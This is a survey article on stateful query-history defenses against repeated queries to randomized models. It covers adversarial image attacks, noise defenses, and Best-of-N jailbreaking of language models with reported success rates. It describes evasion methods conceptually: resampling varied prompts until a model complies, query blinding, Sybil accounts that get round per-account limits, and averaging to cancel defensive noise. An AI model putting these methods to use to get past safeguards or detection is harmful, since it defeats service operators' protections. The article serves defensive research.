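# Stateful query-history defenses against repeated queries to randomized models

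## Randomized models, repeated queries and query histories

A stateful query-history defense protects a machine learning model that people use over a network. The company running the model records past queries and compares each new query with them, on the theory that an attack leaves a pattern across queries even when each one looks harmless. A stateless defense evaluates each query alone. *TwinGate* (2026), a design for language model services, defines a stateless decision as one that depends only on the current query q_t, and a stateful decision as one that also depends on the history H_{t−1} = {q_1, …, q_{t−1}}. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) brought the idea to image classifiers, at a time when researchers had found serious flaws in most of the published defenses against manipulated images.

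Those manipulated images are adversarial examples. If a classifier f labels an image x correctly, an adversarial example is a second image x′ that lies within a small distance ε of x but gets a different label (f(x′) ≠ f(x)). A person looking at an altered picture of a dog still sees a dog. The counterpart for language models is the jailbreak, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way of obtaining responses that the model would otherwise refuse.

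An attacker who holds a copy of the model (the "white-box" case) can calculate which changes to an image will mislead it. An attacker without a copy has to find those changes by querying the service. In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker sends an image, checks the output, alters the image slightly and sends it again, keeping the alterations that help. The search is slower when the service returns only the top label instead of a confidence score for every label. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual length of such an attack at between a thousand and a million queries. Most of those queries are near-copies of one another, so a defense that keeps a query history can detect them. It cannot detect an attacker who builds the adversarial example offline, on a substitute model, and submits it once. Chen and his co-authors concede that their method, by definition, has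 this limitation.

A randomized model can give different answers to the same input. Sometimes the defender adds the randomness on purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) points out that query-based attacks assume the output corresponds exactly to the input sent, and that a little noise on the input breaks this assumption. Language models, by contrast, are random because they normally draw each next word from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the draws vary. Even at temperature zero, commercial services did not give fully repeatable outputs in the tests for *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which studies attackers who send up to N variants of a request and keep the first success.

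### Two uses of repetition

Randomness makes any single answer less predictable, but it also gives the attacker a reason to repeat a query. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, borrowed the term "Nag Factor" from research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in. Their attacker submits the same input repeatedly. If the classifier labels that input correctly with probability c on each independent draw, it does so n times in a row with probability cⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows for any c below 1. A deterministic classifier has c equal to 0 or 1, so cⁿ = c and repeating the query gains nothing.

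Seen from the attacker's side, with p as the chance that one try succeeds, the same calculation reads

P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a limit of five tries, the chance is about 5%.

The formula holds only if tries are independent and p is fixed, and an average success rate of 1% guarantees neither. Suppose one request in a hundred always succeeds and the other ninety-nine never do. The average is 1%, and sending each request a hundred times still gets only 1% of them to succeed. Real sets of requests fall somewhere between this case and the formula, and Nguyen and colleagues give a similar warning about their own version of the calculation.

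They also tested repetition experimentally, asking Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small, older open-weight model, for 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests from a standard test set. The wording stayed the same, and the temperature was an ordinary 0.8. They reported the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts or target tasks that succeed under stated limits. Here, a request counted as a success if the procedure for judging its 100 answers reported one. The ASR was 100% when any answer without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, and 50% when another language model graded the answers on whether they were specific and convincing. In their main benchmark, with one answer per request, Llama 2-7B had scored zero under both judges. Repetition alone therefore raised the ASR considerably, but the true size of the effect is hard to determine because some of the 100 answers were incoherent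 or off the subject, and a judge's mistakes accumulate by the same formula as the model's. If a judge wrongly passed 1% of refusals, independently each time, about 63% of requests would be counted as successes after 100 refusals each.

The other use of repetition needs no lucky draw. Suppose each answer is a number, such as the classifier's confidence that the picture shows a dog, plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The average of n such answers has variance σ²/n, and therefore noise of

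σ/√n.

Averaging the answers to 100 copies of the same query cuts the noise tenfold. This helps an attacker who relies on small differences between scores to steer an image. Suppose two images have true scores that differ by 0.01, and each answer has noise of 0.05. With one answer per image, the difference between the answers has noise of about 0.07, which hides the gap. Averaging 400 answers per image reduces that noise to about 0.0035, making the gap clear. However, this single comparison takes 800 queries, and the attacker's search may need thousands of comparisons. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) analysed this kind of attacker against a classifier that adds fresh noise to every query. One error term in their bound shrinks as 1/M when the attacker averages M repeats, but other terms remain.

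| Fresh answers (n) | Chance of at least one success, p = 1% | Noise left in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | σ |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.45σ |
| 25 | 22% | 0.20σ |
| 100 | 63% | 0.10σ |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.03σ |

Both columns count fresh answers, meaning independent random draws. A service can stop providing them, without keeping any query history, by fixing its randomness. Lucas and his co-authors did this to randomized smoothing, a defense that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. They reused the same noise for every prediction, and this version resisted repeated queries better than the random one in every setting they tried, including the original design's 100 copies. Fixing the randomness is a simple remedy for exact repeats, but it does not address an attacker who changes the input slightly each time. It is also a poor fit for language model services, whose customers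 often want a different answer when they ask again.

### The parts of a stateful defense

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, broke stateful defenses down into a model, a feature extractor, a query history, a similarity rule with a threshold, and an action. They described four published designs in those terms.

The feature extractor turns each query into a compact description, such as a list of numbers from a neural network or a set of hashes (short codes computed from pieces of the image). Comparing raw images would be slow. Li's group needed 23 minutes to compare one image with a million earlier ones on a six-core server. Raw comparison would also be easy to fool, because a small rotation changes nearly every pixel but barely changes how the picture looks. Storing full images also takes up space and puts users' privacy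 at risk, which Chen's group gave as a reason for storing less.

The query history holds a finite number of these descriptions. A service may keep a fixed number of queries or, as Li's group proposed, clear the history every day or two. Qin's group considered this limit a weakness because an attacker who leaves long gaps between related queries forces the defender to store and search a long history.

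The similarity rule measures how close a new query lies to the stored ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, state a common version. Let E be the feature extractor, Q the history and μ the threshold. The service flags query x_t if

sim(E(x_t), E(x_k)) > μ for at least one x_k in Q.

Feng's group calls such a match a "collision". Other designs average the distance to several of the nearest stored queries, so one accidental resemblance is less likely to trigger detection.

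The threshold determines the false positive rate, the share of ordinary queries that the defense wrongly flags. Chen's group set their threshold so that 0.1% of the images in the classifier's training set would have triggered it, and noted that a service might need a lower rate in practice. At 0.1%, a service handling a million ordinary queries a day would flag a thousand of them. False positives are more likely when ordinary queries are similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which resemble each other as closely as an attacker's queries do.

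Better tuning cannot remove this problem entirely. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved an upper limit on the detection rate for a given false positive rate, assuming a feature extractor that roughly preserves distances between images. A looser threshold catches attack queries that lie further apart, but once it reaches the usual distance between unrelated images, it flags those too. The limit is therefore lower when natural images lie close together, and also when the attacker spreads the queries out. In tests of two image defenses on up to a million images, a higher detection rate always came with more false positives.

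### What follows a detection

The simplest action is to refuse the flagged query. A refused repeat gives no fresh answer, so it helps neither an attacker waiting for a lucky draw nor one computing an average, and an innocent user loses only one answer. Li's group chose refusal for this reason, with the condition that the system must catch a high share of an attack's queries. They separate the attack detection rate, which measures how often the system notices an attack at any point before it succeeds, from query coverage, the share of the attack's queries that it flags. Coverage is the more important measure when refusal is the only response. Suppose the system lets the first query through and catches 95% of the repeats. An attacker who sends 100 copies then gets about six fresh answers and, at p = 1%, has about a 6% chance of success. An attacker who sends 10,000 copies gets about 500 fresh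 answers and almost certainly succeeds. At this coverage, an attacker needs about twenty times as many queries as without the defense, which may or may not be enough protection.

Banning the account stops both uses, including any repeats the rule would have missed. It is also the harshest response to a false positive, and it works only until the attacker opens another account. Chen's group built their scheme around bans and measured it by the number of accounts an attacker would use up, assuming that opening each one takes some resource, such as a valid phone number or credit card.

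Wang's group preferred to return the stored answer from the earlier matching query. This denies the attacker the new random draws needed to retry a request until it succeeds or to average out noise. A request with a 1% chance of success still has only a 1% chance overall, however often the attacker sends it, and averaging a hundred copies of the same number removes none of its noise. A user who accidentally sends the same picture twice still gets a sensible reply, but someone who asks a chatbot for a second, different poem would get the first one again. As with refusal, the protection covers only the repeats that the similarity rule recognizes.

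Li's group also considered returning deliberately misleading answers, but decided against it because plausible false outputs take extra computation and record-keeping, and a carelessly chosen one might give the attacker a valid response.

### One account's history or everyone's

A service can keep a separate history for each account or one history for all users. Separate histories are smaller and treat similar queries from different accounts as unrelated, which avoids penalizing people who happen to send the same popular image. However, they fail against Sybil accounts, which are many accounts controlled by one actor. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* introduced the name and found that, in peer-to-peer networks without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. If an attack has a 1% chance of success per try, a limit of five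 tries per account holds the total chance to about 5%, but 20 accounts allow 100 tries and raise it to 63%.

A shared history removes the advantage of using several accounts, because a copy sent from a second account matches the copy sent from the first. But it also compares every user's queries with everyone else's, which makes innocent matches more likely. Banning accounts also becomes harder to justify, and both shared-history designs that Feng's group compared refuse queries instead.

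An arrangement between these two depends on what the service can infer about who sent each request. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can tell belong together, for example by account. Linking also matters for attacks other than plain repetition, such as a decomposition attack, where the attacker splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests and combines the answers elsewhere. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, in adversarial tests, a monitor for language model agents flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as activity built up within a single conversation.

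### What the attacker learns

An attacker whose query is refused learns that it was too close to an earlier one, and Feng's group observe that such signals leak information about the similarity rule and the stored history. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense or learns from its reactions. In query blinding, an adaptive attack that Chen's group introduced along with their defense, the attacker alters each query so that it no longer resembles earlier ones but still yields an informative answer. Chen's group also suggested delaying the ban by a random number of queries so that the attacker cannot tell which query triggered it. Returning a stored answer reveals less than a refusal, but identical scores for two different images are still suspicious.

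Four questions therefore apply to any stateful defense: what the service stores and for how long, how it links one query to another, what it does after a detection, and what the attacker can learn from that response.

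## Random noise in image classifiers and attackers who average it out

Random Noise Defense, which Qin and colleagues analysed, adds random noise to each submitted image and keeps no query history. If a user submits image x, the classifier receives x + νv, where v is standard Gaussian noise drawn afresh for each query and ν sets the noise's strength. The user gets the scores for the noisy image.

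The defense is aimed at attackers who work from confidence scores. Let f(x) be the lead of the correct label over its nearest rival. The attacker wants to push f below zero, and needs to know which changes to the image lower it. One way to find out is to take a small step of size μ in a random direction u and compare two answers:

slope along u ≈ [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ.

Under the defense, each answer carries its own noise, so the attacker computes this instead:

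[f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / μ.

Over short distances the score f is nearly linear, so the attacker's step shifts it by an amount proportional to μ, and each noise draw shifts it by an amount proportional to ν. The error in the estimated slope is therefore typically about √2 × ν/μ times as large as the slope. This ratio is 1.4 when ν equals μ, and 28 when ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, two of the values used in the experiments.

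Other attackers try a random change and keep it if f goes down, without calculating a slope. The same ratio matters to them, because noise can reverse the sign of a small difference and lead them to keep a change that raises f or discard one that lowers it.

Qin's group proved an upper bound, proportional to (ν/μ + √2/2)², on the number of queries a slope-estimating attack needs. Setting ν equal to μ raises this bound to nearly six times its value without noise. The bound gives a number of queries that is enough for the attacker, so a higher bound doesn't prove that the attacker needs more. More direct evidence comes from tests on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes), where attacks generally failed more often as ν/μ rose.

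### Limits on both sides of the ratio

An attacker who knows about the noise can take larger steps. When the step size μ and the noise size ν were both 0.01, NES, an attack that estimates slopes, almost never failed on CIFAR-10. Qin's group concluded that earlier work, including that of Byun, Go and Kim, had overestimated how well small noise defends a classifier because it ignored larger steps. Larger steps can also hurt the attack, because f looks less like a straight line over longer distances. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

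The defender can raise ν in response, but honest users also receive the noisier answers. At ν = 0.02, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 96.6% to 93.6% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 74.9% to 73.0% for an ImageNet classifier. Further training on noisy images made the classifiers more tolerant of noise, and they kept accuracies of 92.4% and 71.2% at ν = 0.05.

### Averaging the answers

The attacker can also send each image M times and average the scores, which researchers call expectation over transformation (EOT). By the σ/√n rule, averaging reduces the error in the slope to about √(2/M) × ν/μ times the slope. When ν/μ is 20, the attacker needs 800 answers at each point to bring the error down to the size of the slope. Increasing μ tenfold reduces the error as much as 100 repeats would and needs no extra queries, as long as f is still nearly straight over the longer step.

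Qin and colleagues tested M = 1, 5 and 10 under two query limits. The first was 10,000 queries per image in total. The second grew with M, so that averaging did not reduce the number of different points the attacker could try. The Square attack in the table below alters square patches at random and keeps the alterations that help. The percentages are attack success rates, converted from the failure rates the group reported.

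| Attack and images | Query limit | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 × M | 51.6% | 63.9% | 65.8% |
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 51.6% | 54.8% | 55.7% |
| NES, ImageNet | 10,000 × M | 23.8% | 29.5% | 30.9% |
| NES, ImageNet | 10,000 | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.9% |
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 69.9% | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| Square, ImageNet | 10,000 | 64.7% | 80.0% | 82.9% |

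Averaging helped NES only a little, and on ImageNet with a fixed query limit it made NES slightly worse, because the repeats used queries that the attack needed for new steps. NES had a ratio of 20 here, at which ten repeats still leave an error about nine times as large as the slope. The Square attack took larger steps and gained a lot from averaging without any extra queries.

The group described the benefit of averaging as limited, partly because some terms in their bound remain however large M becomes. That argument looks weak, because with unlimited repeats the average settles on a fixed function, the mean of f over all noisy versions of the image. This function changes no faster than f does, so the attacker can estimate its slope as if the service added no noise. The leftover terms come from how the proof bounds the error, not from an obstacle the attacker would meet. The limit on averaging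 is the number of queries it takes.

Noise alone also did less well in the group's own comparison of defenses. When attackers could choose the best μ and M, the Square attack beat the ν = 0.02 defense on 88% of CIFAR-10 images and 90% of ImageNet images. Noise worked better when added to adversarial training, which trains the classifier on manipulated images. Adversarial training alone stopped the Square attack on 50% of CIFAR-10 images, and adding noise raised this to 73%. However, the combined system classified only 87.4% of ordinary images correctly.

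### Noise on the scores or inside the network

A service can also add noise to the scores it returns instead of to the image. Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) argued in *Output Randomization* that this gives the defender better control over accuracy, because the label changes only if the noise is large enough to raise another class's score above the top one. On ImageNet, the QL attack succeeded on every test image without the defense, on 73% with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and on 2% with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

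They then let attackers average 10, 50 or 100 answers. White-box attackers overcame the noise with few samples. Standard ZOO, a black-box attack that also estimates slopes, gained nothing from averaging. After the group replaced the procedure that turns slopes into image changes, ZOO with averaging succeeded on two datasets of small images.

The failure of the standard version is weak evidence against averaging in general. ZOO compared images only 0.0002 apart in a single pixel. Suppose this moves a score by 0.0002 and the noise is 0.01. After averaging 100 answers for each image, the noise in the difference is still about 0.0014, seven times the signal. Park and colleagues thought more samples would have raised the success rate, but they lacked the computing power to check. The white-box attacker's task was easier because it could calculate slopes directly from the model instead of dividing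 one tiny difference by another.

A third option is to put the noise inside the network. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) added it to the hidden features, the numbers a network computes between the image and the scores. Their analysis again depended on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's. It also depended on a second ratio, which compares f's sensitivity to changes in the hidden features with its sensitivity to changes in the image. This second ratio differs between layers, so the defender can pick a layer where the noise disrupts the attack more for the same loss of accuracy.

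On CIFAR-10, a classifier with feature noise still labelled 58.4% of images correctly after a Square attack of 10,000 queries, compared with 27.1% for one with input noise. The two noise levels reduced accuracy on unattacked images by roughly the same amount. When the attacker used the same budget of 10,000 queries but averaged ten answers at each point, accuracy fell to 23.1% with feature noise and 3.2% with input noise.

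### From random noise to fixed distortion

Newer defenses rely less on this kind of noise. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, kept the randomness but applied it to the logits, the raw scores from which a classifier computes its confidence values. They multiplied the logits by one random factor per query. This keeps the labels in the same order, so accuracy does not fall. They reported that the method resisted averaging better than the earlier random defenses.

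Other designs distort the scores by a fixed rule. The best known, a 2022 defense called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), bends the reported lead into a wave, so that in places it rises when the true lead falls. Averaging doesn't help against AAA because a repeated query gets the same answer, but an attacker can exploit the regularities of a fixed rule. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested an attack that alternates between lowering and raising the reported lead, switching direction whenever progress stops. The share of images that AAA still classified correctly under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their defense breaks the wave into short, disconnected pieces with opposite slopes, so that the attacker cannot tell which way to go.

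The most recent entry is the Gradient Confusion Defense, from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026). For each query, the service uses its own model to calculate the direction in which f falls fastest. It then searches for confidence values, altered within a small limit, that would point an attacker away from that direction. If the altered values would change the top label, the service corrects them. The procedure is not random, so attackers gain nothing by averaging here either.

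Javeri's group compared the defenses with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. These are their CIFAR-10 results for the version of the Square attack that caps the change to every pixel:

| Defense | Accuracy lost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% |
| Noise on the image | 1% | 80.5% |
| Noise on the logits | 0.6% | 64.1% |
| Random logit scaling | 0% | 47.3% |
| AAA | 0.1% | 43.4% |
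| Gradient confusion | 0% | 30.7% |

Gradient confusion's lead was smaller against adaptive attackers. On an ImageNet classifier, Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive methods, averaging ten answers and reversing direction. The more successful method in each case succeeded 40.5% of the time against AAA, 36.2% against random scaling and 30.1% against gradient confusion. But in their main results for the same classifier, the ordinary pixel-capped Square attack beat gradient confusion on 33.8% of images. If the adaptive tests used the same cap, 33.8% is the fairer worst case, and the advantage over random scaling shrinks to about two percentage points. Averaging lowered the attacker's success to 24.0%, as expected when nine out of ten queries return nothing new.

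It is also unclear how far the misdirection explains the results. In a trace of ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction implied by the altered scores was on average 25 to 28 degrees off the true one. According to the paper's theory, a 28-degree error makes the attacker misjudge at least about 16% of random changes when the steps are very small. That would slow an attack, but most of its decisions would still be right. Javeri's group concede that their angle measurements don't establish the cause.

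The distortion is a drawback for honest users who need the confidence values. The changes to all the values for an image added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.11 for noise on the image and 0.33 for random scaling. This exceeded the group's limit of 0.5, possibly because of a rescaling step after the search. The extra calculation also made each answer take about 15% longer.

Random scaling, the dashed-line method and gradient confusion all leave the top label unchanged, so they do nothing against an attacker who reads only the label. Dashtbani and colleagues note that label-only attacks usually take thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks take dozens.

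### The trail that averaging leaves

The measured results above concern services without a query history. What a history would add is an inference from the way averaging works.

An attacker who uses 10,000 queries to average ten answers at each point submits only 1,000 different images. The other 9,000 queries are exact duplicates, a pattern visible in a query history but not in any single query. Stronger noise would make the pattern more obvious, since the number of repeats needed for a given precision grows with the square of ν/μ. Noise and a query history could therefore work together, with the history catching the repeats that the noise forces the attacker to make.

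The attacker can avoid exact duplicates by changing each copy a little. The service's noise already moves the image by a random amount of size ν, so extra changes much smaller than ν would hardly affect the average. The defender's similarity rule therefore has to match images that differ slightly. A fixed distortion such as gradient confusion removes the reason to repeat a query, but the search still sends images that are a small step apart. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues remark that many similar queries may arouse suspicion, and Fu and colleagues expect that detection from past queries would force attackers to use fewer queries. Neither group developed the idea further or included it in its tests.

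## Repeated sampling of language models

The image classifiers described so far give varying answers only because someone added noise to them. A language model service gives varying answers by default, because the model samples its words at random. The opening words largely determine whether the reply is a refusal, so a model that refuses a request once may comply when the request is repeated.

Best-of-N jailbreaking exploits the randomness of a model's answers. The attacker sends a forbidden request up to N times, usually with variations, and stops at the first harmful answer. Researchers also run this procedure on a set of harmful requests and report ASR@N, the share of requests for which at least one of N tries succeeds.

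### The 2024 experiments

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which John Hughes and colleagues released in December 2024, used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful test requests. On each try, the researchers made small random changes to how the request was presented, while keeping it readable. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers read every answer it flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it contained any relevant information, even if incomplete.

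"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested eight text systems, most of them commercial models since replaced by newer ones. After 10,000 tries per request, the attack success rate was 89% for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro with its optional safety filter switched off. A single try with the original wording had succeeded on 0.6% of requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of the gain came in the first hundred tries, which reached 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, at a cost of $9 for GPT-4o. The method also worked with requests in images, where success rates ranged from 25% to 88% across models after 7,200 tries, and in speech, where they ranged from 59% to 87%. The version published in 2025 added reasoning models such as o1.

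Changing the prompt mattered more than the model's randomness. After 500 tries at temperature 1, changed prompts had 3.5 to 22 times the attack success rate of plain repeats on three leading text models. Changed prompts still worked at temperature 0, where plain repeats gained almost nothing. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced their success rate after 10,000 tries by 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other text models in between. Making the model deterministic is therefore not enough on its own to stop this attack.

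Hughes's group then sent each successful prompt another 100 times. At temperature 1, the prompts worked again only about 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The paper is inconsistent, giving about 20% in its introduction and 32% for text in a table caption. The six text models in that table range from 15% to 46% and average 29%, which supports the 30% figure. The researchers also asked the models to describe the successful and unsuccessful prompts, and the descriptions revealed no difference between the two groups of prompts. Blocking the exact prompts that have worked before would achieve little, because the attacker doesn't depend on any one of them.

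### Why requests must not be pooled

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ overstates the effect of repetition when p is an average over requests with different success rates. Suppose half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed on 2% of tries. The average is 1%, but 100 tries per request produce at least one success on about 43% of requests, compared with 63% if every request had p = 1%.

| Tries per request | ASR if every p = 1% | ASR if half have p = 0 and half p = 2% |
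|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 50% |

The two test sets look identical after one try and almost identical after ten. Real requests differ in difficulty, and Hughes's group found that mostly the same requests were hard for most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

Estimating p separately for each request causes the opposite error when the sample is small. A request with p = 0.5% has about a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 tries. An evaluator who then estimates its p as zero will predict that it never succeeds, although it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

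Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid both errors by estimating how p is distributed across requests. They assume a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of successes in n tries then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which they fit to the counts from all requests at once. A request with no successes counts as evidence of a low p, not of p = 0. For large N, the share of requests that have never succeeded is approximately

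1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous extension of the factorial. Dividing this expression at N by the same expression at a smaller number n removes β:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

If ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.4, the predicted ASR@1,000 is 84%. With α = 0.2, it is 75%. A small α means that many requests have p close to zero, so success grows slowly. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

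Feng, Liu and colleagues tested the method on the HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two automated judges. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 when they estimated each p separately. Their largest error was about six points. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained attack model on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

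### The dispute over the growth law

Hughes's group had already fitted the power law −log(ASR) = aN^(−b) to their results and used the first 1,000 tries to predict the final ASR with an average error of 4.6 points. Under the Beta model, the curve has this shape because easy requests succeed early and a long tail of harder ones succeeds gradually.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) argue in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that the success rate of repeated attempts can also grow exponentially. Let s be the chance that one answer to a given request is safe. After N tries, the share of requests with no success is the average of sᴺ. This share falls as a power of N if some requests have s arbitrarily close to 1. But if no request has s above 0.9, for example, the share cannot exceed 0.9ᴺ, which is below 0.003% after 100 tries. They saw roughly this difference in Llama 3.2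 3B, a small open model. Many requests had s close to 1 without an attack prompt, but the highest values of s were about 0.9 with a prompt optimized to break the model's refusals.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both laws. He ran up to 10,000 variants of each of 400 harmful requests on small open models. A power law has a constant exponent, but the one he measured rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 at N between 100 and 1,000. He replaces the Beta distribution with one in which the logarithm of p is roughly normal, which makes very hard requests rarer. He attributes the exponential growth to small test sets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once nearly all the others have succeeded, the remaining failure rate is that request's (1 − p)ᴺ divided by the number of requests. In random subsets of his data, the exponential phase began later when the subset was larger, as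 this explanation predicts.

The finite-set argument is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show that Halder's group saw only this effect. The group observed exponential growth with optimized attack prompts, which Biroli says his model does not cover. Most of Biroli's experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of a commercial service cannot do. He also checked the structure of his model with text changes.

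The choice between Biroli's law and the Beta law hardly matters to a service setting a limit of five or ten tries. On one of Biroli's two main models, the two laws were equally accurate up to about 300 tries, and on the other they diverged within a few hundred. With more tries, the Beta law misjudged the share of surviving requests by a factor of up to about two, while Biroli's law was off by about a quarter. That difference matters for predicting whether any request will survive a million tries.

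### Which tries and successes count

All these laws assume that N tries are N different attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that one of their own experiments broke this assumption. They had sent a fixed prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so they had made one attempt and copied it. The mistake was hard to see because each stored answer looked normal. They now recommend counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by N. After they raised the temperature to 1 and reran the experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in their main tests. A low ratio can also occur without this mistake, because a filter that blocks every try will return the same refusal each time.

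The choice of judge can change the result as much as the number of tries. In the test by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 100 unchanged repeats gave an ASR of 100%, 80% or 50% depending on the automated judge, and about 42% in an informal manual reading. Biroli found a similar gap when people reviewed a sample of answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed that the answer was harmful in 14% of the cases flagged by his main judge and 79% of those flagged by a second. His growth law predicted well with either judge, but the absolute success rates are much less certain, so a high ASR@N needs human review.

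### What a query history could do

A service that keeps a query history could limit the number of tries, recognize variants of a refused request, or answer a recognized variant with the earlier refusal. The 2024 results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly indicate how well recognition would have to work. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 variants of each request, the service blocks every variant it recognizes, and the variants it misses are as effective as the rest. In the table below, 78% and 41% are the reported results for 10,000 and 100 tries. The other two values come from a power law drawn through those points.

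| Variants recognized | Fresh answers per request | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 78% |
| 90% | about 1,000 | about 62% |
| 99% | about 100 | 41% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | about 18% |

Recognizing 99% of the variants would cut the ASR by only about half, because so much of the attacker's success comes in the first hundred tries. The defense would need to recognize almost every variant to bring the ASR close to that of a single try.

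Limiting tries to 100 leaves a success rate of 41%, and limiting them to ten leaves about 18%, as in the right-hand part of the table. However, the service still has to recognize which queries are tries at the same request. A cap on all refused requests from an account avoids that problem, but it also affects people who ask many different questions near the boundary of what the model will answer. Either cap protects less when each try is more likely to succeed. Hughes's group reached a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 274 tries instead of 6,000 by combining random changes with another known jailbreak.

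*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes recognizing repeated requests by measuring how close in meaning new requests are to ones the service has already denied. Comparing the text itself would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard clean-up, which removes differences such as capitalization and spacing, to prompts with random text changes, and no two variants became identical. It is an open question whether comparing meaning would work better. A capable model can still read the changed request, but the changes may more easily cause errors in the smaller model that computes the similarity.

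Answering a repeated query with the earlier refusal would do deliberately what Zhang's group did by accident, and would give an attacker one try instead of N. This works only if the first answer was a refusal, because storing an answer in which the model happened to comply would preserve the failure.

### Tests close to the question

No published test seems to have measured how much a query-history defense reduces the success of Best-of-N. The closest results come from defenses that evaluate each prompt separately and from one that monitors a stream of prompts for a different purpose.

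*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) uses a second language model to evaluate each prompt before the main model answers. This reportedly blocked between 99.8% and 100% of Best-of-N prompts that had already succeeded. The result is strong for a stateless defense, and a service that could rely on it would have less need for a query history. But replaying old successes is an easier test than facing an attacker who keeps drawing new variants until one passes both models. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) measures this harder case for its own filter, counting an attack as successful if the filter allows any of the first N variants. The paper also provides a mathematical guarantee on the filter's risk, but states that it does not cover an attacker who sends repeated queries.

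*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) comes closer to a stateful defense. Its detector, Persist-3, reads a stream of prompts and escalates every prompt after the first alarm. In a comparison kept from an earlier version of the paper, covering 940 streams, this policy blocked 67.5% of previously successful attack prompts, while two methods that judge prompts individually blocked 41.0% and 30.4%. The advantage suggests that acting on a whole stream can stop prompts that look harmless alone. The paper notes that this advantage is not a reduction in ASR, and an attacker who needs only one success may still find it among the 32.5% of prompts that got through.

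### Ordinary users who ask again

People also repeat requests for innocent reasons, such as retrying after a dropped connection or pressing "regenerate" to get a different draft. A service can avoid flagging most of these users by comparing new queries only with requests the model has refused, so asking for a fifth version of a poem never triggers the defense.

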